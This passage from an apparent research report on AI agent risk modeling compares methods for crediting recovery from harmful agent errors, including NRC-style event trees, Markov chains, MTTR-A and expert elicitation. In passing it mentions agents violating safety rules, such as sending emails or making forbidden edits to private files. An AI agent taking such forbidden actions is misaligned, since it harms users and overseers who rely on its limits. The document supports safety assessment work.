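Murray and colleagues considered models with explicit times to failure and repair, but decided against them because such models have many states and need parameters that people rarely observe. Instead, they use a static Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it. This is a reasonable choice for estimating a year of attacks with little data. It can also include recovery if an analyst adds a single event for "recovery comes too late", as a nuclear event tree does, but the analyst would still need a probability for that event.

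Two other methods treat risk similarly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) places risks in defined probability bands. According to Murray and colleagues, its suggested formula multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. Any recovery would have to be included in the last of these. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), safeguards lower the estimated risk by making misuse slower and more expensive, which is prevention rather than recovery.

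Models of agents come closer to the nuclear approach. *SafetyDrift* (2026) predicts when an agent will violate a safety rule. It tracks whether the agent's actions so far are reversible, but it treats a violation as permanent because a sent email can't be taken back. This is right for leaked data, but it would overstate the lasting harm of a violation that someone could fully reverse, such as a forbidden edit to a private file.

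*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to records of agents' runs, each of which ends in success or failure. Recovery from an error can appear in this model as a transition between intermediate states. The next move depends only on the current state, so an old error has the same chance of recovery as a new one in the same state. On the desktop tasks, however, agents were less likely to recover from older errors. An analyst would therefore need separate states for easy and hard errors, or for new and old ones. The paper says that the results are meaningful only if tests show that the chain fits.

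*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery, an engineering measure, to groups of AI agents. It includes the time needed to detect that the agents' reasoning has drifted, an advantage over measures that begin at detection. But the data come from simulated drift, and the true mean is infinite if the agents never recover from some errors.

None of these models uses measured recovery times to justify credit for recovery from a real, harmful agent error. Murray and colleagues represent uncertainty by asking experts for ranges and carrying them through the calculation, while *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that work on catastrophic AI risks usually conveys uncertainty through narrative or alternative scenarios instead of explicit probabilities.

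### No credit or expert judgment

Until better data exist, an analyst can either give no recovery credit, which sets the nonrecovery probability to 1, or ask experts for an estimate. Giving no credit prevents an unsupported number from making a dangerous system look safe, and it gives developers a reason to run trials. The NRC treats most repairs similarly in its general plant models.

However, a nonrecovery probability of 1 is clearly wrong for many errors, and it can distort priorities. An agent that often spoils drafts that have a full version history might look more dangerous than one that occasionally pays the wrong person. A developer who built a better restore system would also see no reduction in the modeled risk.

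Expert judgment avoids these problems, but there is little evidence that it would be accurate here. Murray and colleagues have experts make individual estimates, discuss them and then revise them, giving a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess. As a check, they secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with a long record of incidents, and experts on agent recovery have had far less chance to learn from their mistakes.

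Wide uncertainty also reduces the credit that experts can justify. Suppose they believe that the nonrecovery probability is between 0.01 and 0.5, and that its logarithm is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The middle value is 0.07, but the average is

(0.5 − 0.01) / ln(0.5 / 0.01) = 0.125.

The average is the right number for an expected risk, and it lowers the estimate by a factor of 8, compared with a factor of 100 at the optimistic end. The true average could be higher if the experts' range is too narrow. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme outcomes.

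The two approaches suit different decisions. NRC has its analysts first run a model with the failed event's probability set to 1 to find all the important sequences where recovery could matter. An AI developer could do the same, then use expert ranges to decide which recoveries are worth testing. When the credit would determine whether a system is safe enough to deploy, expert judgment is too weak a basis, and the developer should claim only what trials support. This rule is not demanding for recoveries that are easy to practice. Twenty-nine independent trials of restoring a deleted database, all successful within the deadline, would support a tenfold credit for that kind of error, which is more than the experts' range in the example would justify.
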